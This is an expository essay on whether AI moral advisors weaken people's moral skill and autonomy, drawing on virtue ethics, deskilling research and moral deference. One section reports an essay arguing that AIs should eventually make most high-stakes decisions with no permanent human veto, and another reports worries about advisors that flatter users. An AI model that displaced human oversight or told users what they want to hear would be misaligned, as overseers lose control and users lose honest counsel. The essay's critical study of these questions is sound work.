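# Do AI moral advisors weaken moral skill and autonomy? The virtue ethicists' warning and its critics

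## What are AI moral advisors, and what do virtue ethicists mean by moral skill?

An AI moral advisor is software that tells people what they morally ought to do, or helps them work it out. Some philosophers propose using such software to improve human conduct. Virtue ethicists, who put character at the centre of ethics, warn that people who leave moral judgments to a machine will not get the practice they need to judge well.

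### The proposal

Philosophers discuss these advisors as a form of moral enhancement, which covers any intervention meant to make people morally better in their motives, judgment or conduct. *The Morality of Moral Neuroenhancement* (Douglas, 2015) counts introspection, literature, calm moral discussion and moral education among the traditional means. Much of the earlier debate, though, was about drugs and genetic change. In that debate, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that scientific progress will let a few malevolent people do enormous harm, so humanity urgently needs a better moral character, by biomedical means if research can make them work.

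In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017, in print 2018), Giubilini and Savulescu proposed a means of enhancement that does not alter the brain. In their opening example, someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup, but she doesn't know what it is made of or whether the waste from the nearest bin ever reaches a recycling plant, and she has no time to find out. So she often picks the wrong bin. Her values are sound, but she lacks the information and time to live up to them.

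Giubilini and Savulescu think that much of human morality goes wrong, and they identify three kinds of failing. First, people process information poorly. They lack facts or misweigh the ones they have, as when fear of an outcome makes it seem likelier than it is. Second, people judge inconsistently. Committed egalitarians have racist intuitions that distort their particular judgments, and people in general react more strongly to rare large losses of life than to frequent small ones. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which sicken and kill far more people, did not. Third, people are weak-willed. They may judge correctly and then act otherwise, sometimes for bodily reasons such as low blood sugar, which can make them aggressive.

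Giubilini and Savulescu give two reasons for preferring an AI advisor to a drug that makes people more moral. First, opponents of biomedical enhancement object mostly to the means, which they think threaten authenticity, dignity or human nature, but they accept making people more moral through schooling. An advisor that stays outside the body, and that its owner can ignore, looks more like schooling, so Giubilini and Savulescu hold that the burden of proof shifts to the opponents. Second, a user can judge a device from outside, whereas a person whose dispositions a drug has altered must use those same dispositions to decide whether the drug worked. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that this helps only somewhat, since users rely on their own moral criteria both to instruct the advisor and to assess its answers.

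### How the advisor would work

The advisor first needs the user's principles. The user may directly enter principles such as protecting the environment or sparing animals suffering. Most people have no moral theory to enter, so the software could instead ask them what they think is appropriate in various situations, store the answers and work out rules that fit. Users could also choose a ready-made advisor. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but is unsure what that requires in a given case could use one that a Catholic moral expert helped to program.

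Once it has the user's principles, the software gathers the facts relevant to them. Giubilini and Savulescu compare this to a restaurant app, which takes a map of the city, filters it by price and distance, and returns a few addresses. If the user adds a filter for factory-farmed meat, the app is already applying a moral criterion. In the case of the cup, the relevant facts are its material and what happens to the contents of each bin. The software then checks the available actions against the principles, calculating expected consequences to the extent that the principles give them weight. For a strict utilitarian, only consequences would count, while a religious user might give other criteria more weight. Finally, the software recommends an action and may rank the other options below it by how well they comply with the principles.

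Any such recommendation has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do x." For example, if you want to spare the environment, you ought to use the bin down the road. The user, not the advisor, decides that the environment matters by entering that principle.

Because users might enter vile principles, Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of moral experts build in basic filters to keep the advisor from recommending, for example, killing or theft. They accept that killing is occasionally permissible, as in the defence of others, and that the advisor would be unreliable in such cases, but they think these cases are very rare.

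The design directly addresses two of the three failings by giving users better information and helping them apply principles more consistently. It does not directly strengthen the will, since anyone can read good advice and ignore it, so Giubilini and Savulescu turn to further technology. Sensors might warn a user whose blood sugar is low to put off a difficult conversation. Neurofeedback, in which people learn to alter their own brain activity by watching a readout of it, might strengthen empathy, though Giubilini and Savulescu describe research on it as still in its infancy.

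The "ideal observer" in their title comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who in 1952 offered a theory of what moral statements mean. Roughly, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, perhaps with approval. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all vividly in mind at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion about it, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. Critics objected that nobody fits this description. Giubilini and Savulescu think a person with the right software could come closer to it than a person alone.

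Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor is consistent and dispassionate, like Firth's observer, and it is disinterested unless the user instructs it to favour someone. It is not a normal person, but they point out that a normal person would be using it. It differs more from Firth's observer in knowledge and authority. Firth's observer had to know all the non-moral facts, because a theory that defines morality cannot begin by assuming which facts are morally relevant. A working device has to select facts, and it does so according to the user's values. Two users with different values can therefore get different advice about the same situation, whereas Firth's observer would reach one verdict for everybody. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this relativism deliberately, and argue that it lets the advisor respect its users' autonomy. They also expect some of the advice to be unwelcome, and count that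 as a benefit. A utilitarian whose advisor recommends giving away half of her income may decide to give a third instead, or may conclude that she was never really a utilitarian.

Giubilini and Savulescu have since criticized the design in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), written with Porsdam Mann and other colleagues. They object that it relies on values the user has stated, while people's values change with experience and are often unclear even to themselves. They would rather fine-tune a language model on a person's own writings and past decisions and let it infer what the person values. This system is hypothetical, and they call its feasibility uncertain. They also place the 2017 advisor between two other kinds: one that gives verdicts based on values its makers chose, and a Socratic assistant that questions the user's reasoning and leaves the verdict to the user.

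People have begun to take their personal dilemmas to general chatbots, which were not built to Giubilini and Savulescu's 2017 design. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), roughly 6 per cent of a sample of conversations with the company's chatbot in March and April 2026 came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of nine topics in these conversations, but about three-quarters concerned health, careers, relationships or money. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, 45 per cent of the 121 participants asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12 per cent never did. Many of these questions probably had little to do with morality. The 2017 design also begins with users stating their principles, whereas chatbot users can do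 so but need not, and Anthropic trains its model towards conduct the company describes in a document it calls a constitution.

### Virtue, practical wisdom and moral skill

The warning about AI moral advisors comes from virtue ethics, one of the three main approaches in moral philosophy. When someone needs help, a utilitarian will point to the good consequences of helping, a deontologist to a rule that requires it, and a virtue ethicist to the fact that helping would be charitable or benevolent. In this tradition, a virtue is a settled character trait, acquired through practice, that disposes a person to act well and for the right reasons.

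The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003, revised 2026) explains that someone who deals honestly for fear of being caught is not an honest person. An honest person avoids making a false statement because it would be a lie. She also prefers honest friends, dislikes stories of successful trickery and is pleased when honesty prevails. Because honesty involves these motives and attitudes, one honest act, or even a series of them, is weak evidence that someone has the trait.

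Aristotle holds in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody is born with virtues. We have sight before we use it, but we acquire virtues by practising them, as we do crafts. People become builders by building, and just by doing just acts. Philosophers call this habituation, and it can go badly. Playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, and a person who runs from every danger becomes a coward.

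Habituation in this sense involves understanding as well as repetition. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor describes how it works for honesty. In her account, beginners need guidance from someone who is already honest. With repetition they come to see for themselves what honesty is and to value it, and they learn whom to tell the truth to, when, how, and how much of it to tell. The paper is about automated weapons and cyber systems and does not discuss moral advisors.

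Besides the habit, such a learner is acquiring practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to see what a particular situation morally requires and to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it by comparing well-meaning adolescents with wise adults. Both have good intentions, but the adolescents still get things wrong because they don't yet know what helps and harms people. They might hide a painful truth from someone who needs to hear it. Wise adults have this knowledge and can also tell which feature of a situation matters most. People who follow moral rules still need this ability, because they have to notice which features of a case a rule applies to.

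Aristotle says in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a young man may be good at geometry but cannot have practical wisdom (*phronesis*, translated as "prudence" in the Standard Ebooks edition). Practical wisdom deals with particular facts, which become familiar only through experience. In his example, a person who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will cure people less well than a person who knows only that chicken is wholesome.

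Moral skill is the practised ability to notice the moral features of a situation, judge them and respond to them. Vallor treats it as necessary for virtue but not sufficient. Even people who sincerely want to do right will fail without it, but those who have it may still be unreliable, or may act well for reasons that have nothing to do with morality, like a manager who knows exactly how to apologise and does so only when a lawsuit threatens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* uses "skill" more broadly, describing the virtues themselves as complex rational, emotional and social skills. Vallor needs the narrower sense because she worries that automation removes opportunities to practise moral skill, and that virtue then fails for lack of it.

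### Doing the right thing on instruction

Aristotle uses grammar to explain how a right act can fall short of virtue. A person can produce a correct sentence by luck, or "at the suggestion of another", but he is a grammarian only if the correctness comes from his own knowledge. Virtue requires more than this. A well-made product of a craft is good whatever its maker had in mind, but a person acts justly only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and unchanging character. Aristotle adds that for virtue the knowledge counts for little, while the choice and the character, which come from doing just acts often, count for everything.

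Suppose an office worker has made a costly error and a colleague is getting the blame. He asks an advisor what to do, it recommends owning up, and he does. The act is just, and he presumably meets the condition of knowledge, at least on a plain reading, because he knows he is confessing to his own error. But if he would have kept quiet had the advisor recommended silence, he chose to follow the recommendation rather than to confess for its own sake. And if he would hide the same error next month without an advisor, he did not act from a firm character.

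Taking advice need not have any of these effects. The woman with the empty cup already cares about the environment and lacks only a fact about bins. When she follows the advisor's recommendation, she chooses the act for the reason that, in her view, makes it good. Aristotle doesn't object to advice as such either. He observes that people ask others to help them deliberate about important questions when they distrust their own judgment. He also quotes Hesiod, who ranks the man who knows for himself first, says the man who listens to good advice is good too, and calls the man who does neither useless.

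Aristotle considers whether enough good advice would make practical wisdom unnecessary. We want to be healthy, but we follow the doctor's orders rather than study medicine, so perhaps we could obey people who have practical wisdom instead of acquiring it ourselves. He answers partly that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing, since it is the excellence of one part of the soul. He also relies on the distinction between acts and the people who do them. People who do what the law ordains unwillingly, in ignorance, or for some ulterior reason do what they should but are still not just. Virtue, on his account, not only agrees with the right rule but "implies the presence of the right rule" in the person. The right rule in these matters is practical wisdom, so someone who only borrows it from others does not yet have the virtue.

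## How could automation cost people their moral skills?

Vallor's argument is about how people might come to lack such a rule of their own. Vallor set it out in 2013 for soldiers, whose machines were taking over decisions about the use of force, and it doesn't depend on the machines deciding badly. In outline:

1. Nobody can be virtuous without moral skill.
2. People acquire moral skill only by making moral judgments again and again, with the chance to learn from their mistakes and from people who already have the skill.
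3. Automation can remove the occasions for making those judgments.
4. So automation can undermine virtue.

The first two steps come more or less from Aristotle, and the third comes from the sociology of work.

### From machinists to soldiers

Vallor took the idea of deskilling from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman described how managers in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries split craft work into small tasks and moved the craftsmen's knowledge into machines and procedures. Machinists came to know less while engineers and managers came to know more, and workers who did one small task were easy to replace. Hovd (2023) points out in *Tools of war and virtue* that Braverman cared mainly about power. Society might know as much as before, but workers had lost control of production to the owners.

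Vallor describes the same mechanism but worries about a different loss. She says that deskilling can harm workers, but that some skills are also worth having for their own sake. People mourn the decline of handicrafts even where factory goods are just as good, because they value the human ability to make beautiful and useful objects. She thinks moral skills have far more of this kind of value.

Vallor is also cautious because of the history of deskilling. Scholars have used the concept less in recent decades because computers seemed to raise skills as often as they lowered them. A clerk who no longer had to file and copy could take on harder work. Vallor therefore treats whether a technology deskills people as "an empirical question" about the setting in which they use it. She also doesn't think machines are the only cause, since an army that tells its officers to follow decision trees and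 legal templates deprives them of practice too. In a 2015 paper that extends the argument to civilian life, she calls the future of human character "ambiguous". She thinks the same technologies could teach moral skills, but that neither the market nor the wider culture is pushing them that way.

### Approving a counterattack

In the 2013 paper, Vallor imagines an algorithm that defends government networks and launches a counterattack on the source of any intrusion. She supposes that its responses are proportionate and hit the right target. The military still wants a human "on the loop", so a supervisor must approve or reject each counterattack.

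Vallor argues that people can overrule a decision with any authority only if they have made similar decisions many times, seen how they turned out, and been corrected by experts. This supervisor has never made such a decision, because the algorithm now makes them, and before long nobody will be left who could train her. The rule that a human must approve the decisions then stays in force even though the human lacks the competence to judge them.

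Vallor finds no good alternative way for the supervisor to learn. Textbooks on the ethics of war can't replace practice, and she doubts that simulators have enough moral gravity. The army could instead expect moral expertise of its programmers, but they would need practice too. So she recommends automating only the decisions that humans get consistently and gravely wrong, and leaving soldiers plenty of other decisions to make.

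Vallor's assumption that the algorithm chooses well creates a difficulty, though. If it always picks a just response, an inexperienced supervisor who approves everything does no harm. To show that the supervisor's inexperience matters, Vallor has to say either that the algorithm will sometimes fail or that moral skill is valuable even if it never does.

### When the machine fails, and when it doesn't

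The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, the plan for an Australian National University research project directed by the philosopher Seth Lazar, applies it to morality. The better an automated system works, the less practice people get, yet they need more skill than ever when it fails, because it can handle the easy cases and fails on the hard ones. People are good at stretching what they know to fit strange new cases, but they get that ability from dealing with simple ones. Lazar's group adds that moral norms change, while a system that learns from past data reproduces past values, so somebody has to be able to tell when it needs correcting.

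The plan was written when software suggested wording for messages but did not yet give moral advice. Its description of AI as "notoriously easy to spoof" fits current models less well. But Bainbridge's irony still applies as models improve, because a supervisor who steps in once in ten years will be rustier than one who steps in every week.

Vallor relies more on the value of the skill itself. Her 2015 paper covers three domains. Automated weapons take decisions about force away from soldiers. New media, with their constant switching between screens, may weaken the attention people need to notice what others require of them. And a robot that looks after an ageing parent may deprive the family of the practice through which people learn to care for someone. None of these machines is a moral advisor, because their users hand over or neglect an activity, such as fighting or caring, rather than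 ask what they ought to do.

Vallor holds that in all three domains, better results from the machine would not cancel the human loss. This claim is fairly modest, because a loss can still count without outweighing the gain. She accepts that any moral assessment of autonomous weapons would have to consider a fall in civilian deaths, and she would let machines take over where human error is intolerable. The comparison with handicrafts does little to show that the loss outweighs the gain, since plenty of people regret the disappearance of weavers and still buy factory cloth. So the intrinsic value of moral skill is a reason to keep practicing it in some decisions, but not in all of them.

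Lazar's group suggests a stronger reason, which they trace to Kant. Respecting other people may partly consist in thinking hard about any decision that will seriously affect their lives. If so, handing such a decision to a machine wrongs the person affected, however much practice the decision-maker gets elsewhere.

### Does the practice have to come from the same work?

Hovd objects to the second step. In the 2015 paper, as he quotes it, Vallor says that soldiers have to experience war to learn what courage and discipline mean. Hovd replies that this would make military courage a separate virtue, unconnected to ordinary courage. He finds that implausible, because most modern soldiers see too little fighting to form any habits from it. He also thinks Vallor's view would undermine civilian control of the army, since members of Congress would have no basis for judging what soldiers do.

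His counterexample is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor herself admires. In 1968 Thompson landed between fleeing Vietnamese villagers and advancing American troops to stop the massacre at My Lai. He came from a Georgia family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around them. He had been a Boy Scout and was active in his church. Hovd argues that if that upbringing helped prepare Thompson for My Lai, someone with a similar background might supervise autonomous weapons well without first having done the work those weapons take over.

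Hovd's reply is stronger against the passage he quotes than against the 2013 argument, which requires only practice in decisions of the same "or a similar kind". It is also less reassuring about moral advisors than about weapons. A targeting system takes over one kind of decision and leaves soldiers to make their own decisions about family, friends and church, but a general chatbot answers questions about those parts of life. If people took most of their dilemmas to it, they might have little practice elsewhere to make up for what they missed.

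Lazar's group expects to conclude from its inquiry that people need practice to learn moral judgment, though it takes seriously the possibility that study and argument are enough. To judge well, a person has to be sensitive to what matters morally in a situation, and the group thinks it unlikely that anyone develops this sensitivity without a good deal of experience.

Even if moral judgment were purely intellectual, some kinds of automation would still threaten it. The group imagines a high court replaced by an AI that announces who won without giving reasons. Lawyers would learn to predict its rulings and would stop thinking about what justifies them. On the intellectual view, an advisor that gives good reasons might be an excellent teacher, but one that gives only verdicts would teach people to guess its answers.

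Hovd keeps the idea of deskilling but applies it to institutions. He compares soldiers to basketball players. When the NBA widened the lane in front of the basket to curb its tallest stars, those players became less effective even though they hadn't changed. Drones, he argues, did something similar to the American military. They reduced the money, training and political risk involved in air strikes, so the government could carry out many more of them. Officials defended the strikes on the grounds that killing enemy leaders from the air was nothing new, and so never had to ask what it was like for civilians to live permanently under armed surveillance. The institution had changed what it was doing, and its leaders' moral habits no longer suited the work, though no drone operator had to lose any skill for this to happen.

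On Hovd's view, moving moral knowledge from professionals into software and procedures is largely harmless, so long as the institution keeps it. Vallor can't agree, given the value she places on skilled people. Hovd's view is also hard to apply outside the professions. An army exists to protect a state, so one can ask whether it still does that well, but someone wondering how to treat her sister isn't part of an organisation with such a purpose.

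### Time for better things

Automation also frees time, which people could use to develop other moral skills. Lazar's group gives the example of parents who can be more involved with their children because robots buy the groceries and cook. The group also expects AI to make new kinds of moral behaviour possible, much as modern technology lets people help strangers on other continents without moving there.

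In the past, automation eventually opened up new and richer fields for human expertise. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, Vallor (2017) doubts that this will happen again by itself, because she thinks present technical, political and economic conditions may prevent it. Rousse and Scapini, writing about expertise in general in the *Journal of Expertise*, expect a new skill of "orchestrating" AI systems to emerge. But they warn that the same systems may eliminate the junior jobs in which people develop the judgment this skill requires.

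The example of the parents also works better for robots than for advisors. A parent who gives up a chore like cooking dinner can still decide how to deal with a child who has lied. A moral advisor saves the time the parent would spend making that decision, and so takes away practice in moral judgment.

### Knowing what to wish for

In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), Vallor turned to remedies. She argues that new technologies change life too quickly for anyone to foresee their effects well enough to rely on fixed rules or on calculations of future happiness. In the book's introduction, *Envisioning the good life In the 21st century and beyond*, she proposes that people instead cultivate "technomoral virtues", which are existing moral capacities adapted to life with new technology. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she lists twelve, among them honesty,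 courage, care and humility, and seven elements of the self-cultivation that produces them. The seven include examining oneself, noticing what matters morally in a situation, and judging what to do about it.

Someone who types a dilemma into a chatbot has already noticed it, and she may examine herself while describing it. If she delegates anything, it is mainly the judging. Other software could do the noticing too. In the introduction, Vallor mentions life-coach apps that nudge people to lower their voices, call their mothers or write nicer emails to employees. She gives these apps one sentence, alongside driverless cars and trading algorithms, in a passage about who will do humanity's "moral labor" in the future.

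The book's chapter on human enhancement shares its title with an earlier article, *Knowing What to Wish For*. In that article, Vallor (2011) argued that people need practical wisdom to decide which goals are worth pursuing with technology. Following the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, she suspected that people in a technological mass culture may increasingly lack this wisdom. They could then gain the ability to remake themselves without a good idea of what to become.

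Her target was radical enhancement, such as genetic engineering, but the objection also applies to Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor. If a user gives it foolish principles and its filters don't catch them, it will apply them consistently. An unwelcome recommendation may make the user think again, but deciding whether the principle or the recommendation is at fault takes the judgment that the advisor was meant to support.

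Vallor's own remedy faces a similar circularity, which she calls a bootstrapping problem, because people who lack wisdom have trouble seeing that they need more of it. She proposes gradual progress, in which a little moral education leads people to build and choose better technology, which supports better habits, and so on. An AI advisor could be one of those steps if using it gave people more practice in judging.

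### From decisions to advice

Vallor comes closer to everyday moral advice in *The AI Mirror* (2024), where she borrows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's phrase "space of reasons". In a passage quoted in Graeff's *The AI Mirror book review* (2025), she describes being in that space as being able "to hear, identify, offer, and evaluate reasons, typically with others". The space of moral reasons includes private reflection on a dilemma and public argument about how to live together. Vallor says machine learning models can reach answers while bypassing this space altogether.

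*In a Mirror, Dimly*, Vallor's lecture on the book, describes a person who wants to repair a damaged friendship. A chatbot quickly gives her a confident answer, so she doesn't need to think any further. Vallor compares this to riding a flying robot to the top of a mountain. The passenger learns nothing about the mountain and will be no better at climbing the next one. More capable models would not reassure Vallor. The worst case, in Vallor's view, is a machine that could do all the work of a mind, because people would then have even less reason to think.

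Vallor also complains that the reasons a model gives are a plausible story rather than a record of how it reached its answer. The BJPS Review of Books review of *The AI Mirror* describes this opacity as a serious obstacle, for Vallor, to negotiating with AI in the space of reasons. It seems less serious for personal advice. If a chatbot tells you to apologise first because your friend has already tried twice, you can judge whether that is a good reason without knowing how the model arrived at it.

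None of this shows that advice deskills people. The third step of the argument says that automation removes occasions for judgment, but advice doesn't remove any, because the user can always reject it. To extend the argument to advisors, one has to add that people who can get a verdict will often act on it without working the matter out for themselves. (Vallor dealt with such advisors directly in a paper she co-wrote in 2022.)

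The supervisor of the counterattacks makes this extra premise look plausible, because she too was free to say no, but that freedom meant little in practice. Someone with a damaged friendship is in a different position. They know the friend, can take a week to decide, and will find out whether the apology worked, which is the kind of feedback the second step requires. Both Vallor and Lazar's group appeal to evidence that people tend to defer to automated systems, but a tendency to trust a machine at work may not extend to advice about a friend. In *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, Tsai and Ku (2024) try to reconcile deference to AI with the worry about practical wisdom, and propose a principle of "epistemic heed".

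Vallor doesn't reject every kind of AI advisor. In 2013 she suggested that AI could alert soldiers to morally important features of the battlefield, or give them feedback on how well their decisions fitted norms of honour and restraint. She counted this as moral upskilling because the soldiers would still make the decisions. In the lecture she adds that people can adapt a chatbot to ask questions instead of answering them, but she doesn't expect companies to promote this use, because they are selling relief from effort.

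### Giving up the practice on purpose

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, such as how to use the resources of space. The essay is a pseudonymous writer's personal guest post, published by the research organisation Forethought, and is about governing civilisation, not private dilemmas. It argues that future AIs could be more virtuous than humans, much more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. It adds that past societies committed terrible moral errors without noticing, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them.

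Under the proposal, a general handoff should happen only if there is strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and if they are good at moral philosophy, stable in their preferences, willing to revise their values, and tested on less important decisions. For a time, humans would make decisions in consultation with them. Humans might also keep control of the solar system. But Bentham's Bulldog opposes a permanent human veto, arguing that letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's moves wouldn't improve his chess.

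In chess, though, everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethics is harder to check and promises to take up the problem in a later essay.

The blogger also thinks advice alone would achieve too little, because people would ignore it whenever it was demanding. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. This seems to conflict with the fear that people will defer to their advisors, but both could be true if people accepted undemanding advice and ignored the rest. They would then lose practice without behaving much better.

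Bentham's Bulldog does not discuss how handoff would affect people's own moral skill, yet parts of the plan depend on that skill. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are good enough at philosophy and, if handoff comes early, including a legal process through which humans could take back control. Both safeguards require people who can tell good moral judgment from bad. The people using the legal process might have grown up after the handoff and never made a serious public decision, which would put them in much the same position as Vallor's supervisor.

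## Does following an AI's moral advice weaken a person's autonomy?

A mediator with thirty years' experience who started following a chatbot's verdicts would keep her moral skill, at least at first, and could still work out what to do without the chatbot. But she would be acting on its verdicts instead of her own reasons. The objection is that this weakens her autonomy, which means governing one's conduct by values and reasons that one has reflected on and accepts as one's own. It applies equally to people who never had much moral skill to lose.

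Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, says that autonomous people give some rational thought to the values behind their actions, identify with those values, and have the confidence and self-control to act on them. On this account, someone who is free to reject every piece of advice may still lack autonomy if she accepts it all without thinking.

### Borrowed verdicts

Moral deference means holding a moral belief because a source says so, without grasping the reasons for it. Philosophers were debating it long before chatbots existed, and Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, apply their arguments to AI advisors. They start with an example in which two friends are deciding whether to go for a walk, and one notices rain. He can tell the other that it is raining or point at the window. She learns the same fact either way, but if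 he tells her, her knowledge depends on his reliability, whereas if he points, she can see the rain for herself.

The difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why hardly matters with rain, but Alison Hills argues that it matters in morality. There we need to understand why something is right or wrong in a way we can carry over to new cases. A pupil who takes a teacher's word that stealing from a friend is wrong may know that it is wrong. But if she doesn't see why, she won't know what to think when the next case looks different, and she can't justify herself to anyone who asks. Hills adds that a teacher can't simply hand over understanding, because the pupil has to connect the reasons herself.

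Robert Howell's objection is about character. In a 2014 paper, he imagined an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question. As Landes and colleagues explain his view, someone who becomes a vegan only because a philosopher friend says it is right may behave as a virtuous person would, but her conduct is oddly insincere because she doesn't appreciate what is wrong with eating meat. Relying on her friend's word also won't help her develop the virtue.

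Iskra Fileva thinks everyone owes it to their community to contribute their own moral reasoning, so those who defer to an authority free-ride on those who think for themselves. They also leave others to catch the authority's mistakes. She thinks this rules out deference in many cases, but not all.

Hills's argument shows what deference fails to provide, but not that it takes anything away. Someone who had no idea what to do and now has a correct verdict is better off, and can still look for the reasons later. Deference threatens autonomy mainly when it replaces thinking the person would otherwise have done. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) holds that this often happens when people ask a chatbot about the moral side of a personal dilemma, but says that researchers have to identify where such delegation occurs rather than assume it.

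### Priests, friends and ethicists

These arguments apply to human advisors too. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that people already ask themselves what someone they admire would do, and they cite Peter Singer's view that professional ethicists can be moral experts. If it is wrong to accept a verdict from software without understanding the reasons, it is also wrong to accept one from a priest without understanding them.

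In *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022), Liu, Moore and colleagues, including Vallor, do see differences. Unlike the software, a human mentor has faced moral choices and can share that experience. A good mentor also knows when to step back, while an advisor built to give advice would answer every time. (This is a flaw in the product more than in machines as such, since a company could program its advisor to hold back.) They also worry about who would own the advisor. Only governments and large companies could afford to build a general one, and if its users obeyed without much thought, the owner would in effect be making their moral decisions.

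Fileva's argument is also stronger against machines than against friends or priests. Friends and priests disagree with each other, so a community that defers to many of them has some chance of noticing their errors. If millions of people deferred to the same model, they would share its errors. But a chatbot will keep explaining its reasons as long as the user asks, which most friends and priests won't do. The objection is therefore to deference, which machines make very easy.

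### Advice from the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu reply that their advisor would enhance autonomy, because it applies the user's own principles and she can refuse what it recommends. They also think surprising recommendations could help her towards reflective equilibrium, in which she adjusts her principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. In the narrow version, she stays within one moral outlook, like a utilitarian who settles for giving away a third of her income. In the wide version, she weighs her outlook against its rivals and may abandon it. They think most people can't do this unaided, and that an unwelcome answer from the advisor could get them started.

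This reply seems right for the woman with the empty cup. Learning what the cup is made of gives her more control over her own actions, and nobody objects to deferring to an AI about that.

Liu and colleagues deny that most moral decisions are like this. People don't have one stable set of principles to enter. Their values change with experience, as Giubilini and Savulescu have since accepted, and they weigh the same values differently in different situations. Liu and colleagues consider this flexibility useful and think an advisor shouldn't try to remove it. The software would work from "a transient and noisy snapshot" of the user's values, so she would not be advising herself. They conclude that she would be heteronomous, Kant's term for someone whose will is governed from outside.

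That seems too strong. People who make promises or resolutions also let their earlier values govern their later conduct, and we don't usually think they have lost their autonomy. Autonomy depends on whether the user still accepts the value when the advice arrives. Giubilini and Savulescu's plan for people without a moral theory does raise a problem, though, because a user might follow advice based on a rule that the software had inferred from her answers and that she had never seen or accepted. The software could show her the rule and ask whether she accepts it, but it would then be a different kind of advisor. Relatedly, Queloz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* that truths don't form a neat system, and that this counts against personalised advisors and limits general ones as well.

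Even a user with settled principles may be unable to check the advice. Lara complains that once a user has entered her values, she only accepts or rejects the result and doesn't have to see how it follows from them. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* contrasts this with Kant and Rawls, who asked people to imagine an impartial standpoint for themselves. Those people still did their own reasoning, whereas the advisor gives the user a finished judgment.

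Liu and colleagues support this point with an old puzzle from Sextus Empiricus. To tell good moral advice from bad, you must already know what good moral advice is, and then you hardly need the advisor. But people can recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found, as when someone stuck on a crossword clue sees that a suggested word fits. Still, the puzzle shows that an advisor has to give its reasons. Without them, the user has little to go on except trust, so her freedom to refuse the advice is of little use.

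Liu and colleagues expect many users to accept only the advice they like, since people already dismiss scientific findings that clash with their politics. These users aren't deferring to anyone, but they aren't reflecting either. If the software also learns from what they accept, it may start telling them what they want to hear, which Liu and colleagues call "self-reinforcing cheerleading". The freedom to refuse advice, which was supposed to protect autonomy, would then make it easier for people to avoid examining their values.

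Giubilini and Savulescu partly answer the worry that an AI moral advisor would just flatter its users. They would let the advisor suggest other values and report what admired moral leaders did in similar situations, and they say that ideally it might even be a "persuader". But the more it persuades, the less they can rely on the claim that it only applies the user's own principles.

### Questions instead of verdicts

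Lara wants an advisor that leaves the verdict to the user. He developed the idea of a Socratic assistant with Jan Deckers, and calls his 2021 version SocrAI. The user proposes an answer to a moral question, and the software asks whether her facts are right, what she means by her terms and whether her claims contradict each other. It also tells her what the main ethical theories say about the issue. It could warn her that she is too tired to decide well, or use virtual reality to show her how things look to someone else. The software applies standards of good reasoning but doesn't favor any view of what is right. Lara wants the user to decide better later without the assistant. He thinks that if an advisor gave her verdicts, she would go back to deciding as she did before once she stopped using it.

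Landes and colleagues also favour the Socratic design. They distinguish authority machines, whose output users are meant to follow, from inspiration machines, whose output users are meant to think about. The distinction depends on how the user treats the output, not on its grammar. The question "Are you *sure* you want to order steak?" conveys a verdict, while a flat statement that steak is the right choice because it will bring you the most pleasure might prompt you to wonder how much your pleasure should count. The user has to find the output credible enough to think about, but not so credible that she simply obeys.

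If so, asking questions can't guarantee reflection, though Landes and colleagues sometimes write as if dialogue were enough to prevent deference. A user can work out which answer is expected and give it. Lara's assistant is also less neutral than he suggests, because somebody has to choose its questions. He also holds that moral values must be justifiable from a standpoint in which everyone's interests count equally. He treats this as a formal requirement of morality, but someone who thinks she owes more to her own family could fairly call it a moral position.

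General chatbots can act as either kind of machine, depending on what people ask and how the model replies. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells its model Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots may disempower their users, makes a similar distinction. It rates delegation as moderate when, typically three or more times in one conversation, a user asks what to do and the AI recommends specific actions without helping the user think the decision through.

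### A false expense claim

Suppose Ruth notices that her colleague Martin has claimed £140 for dinner with a client on an evening when she knows the client was abroad. She likes Martin, and he could lose his job over a false claim.

In the first version of the case, Ruth asks an advisor of the kind Giubilini and Savulescu propose. Some months ago she entered honesty and loyalty among her principles and ranked honesty higher. The software looks up the firm's policy, estimates what is likely to happen to Martin, and recommends that she ask him about the claim today and report it tomorrow if he can't explain it. It ranks saying nothing last. Ruth follows the recommendation. Martin has no explanation, so she reports him.

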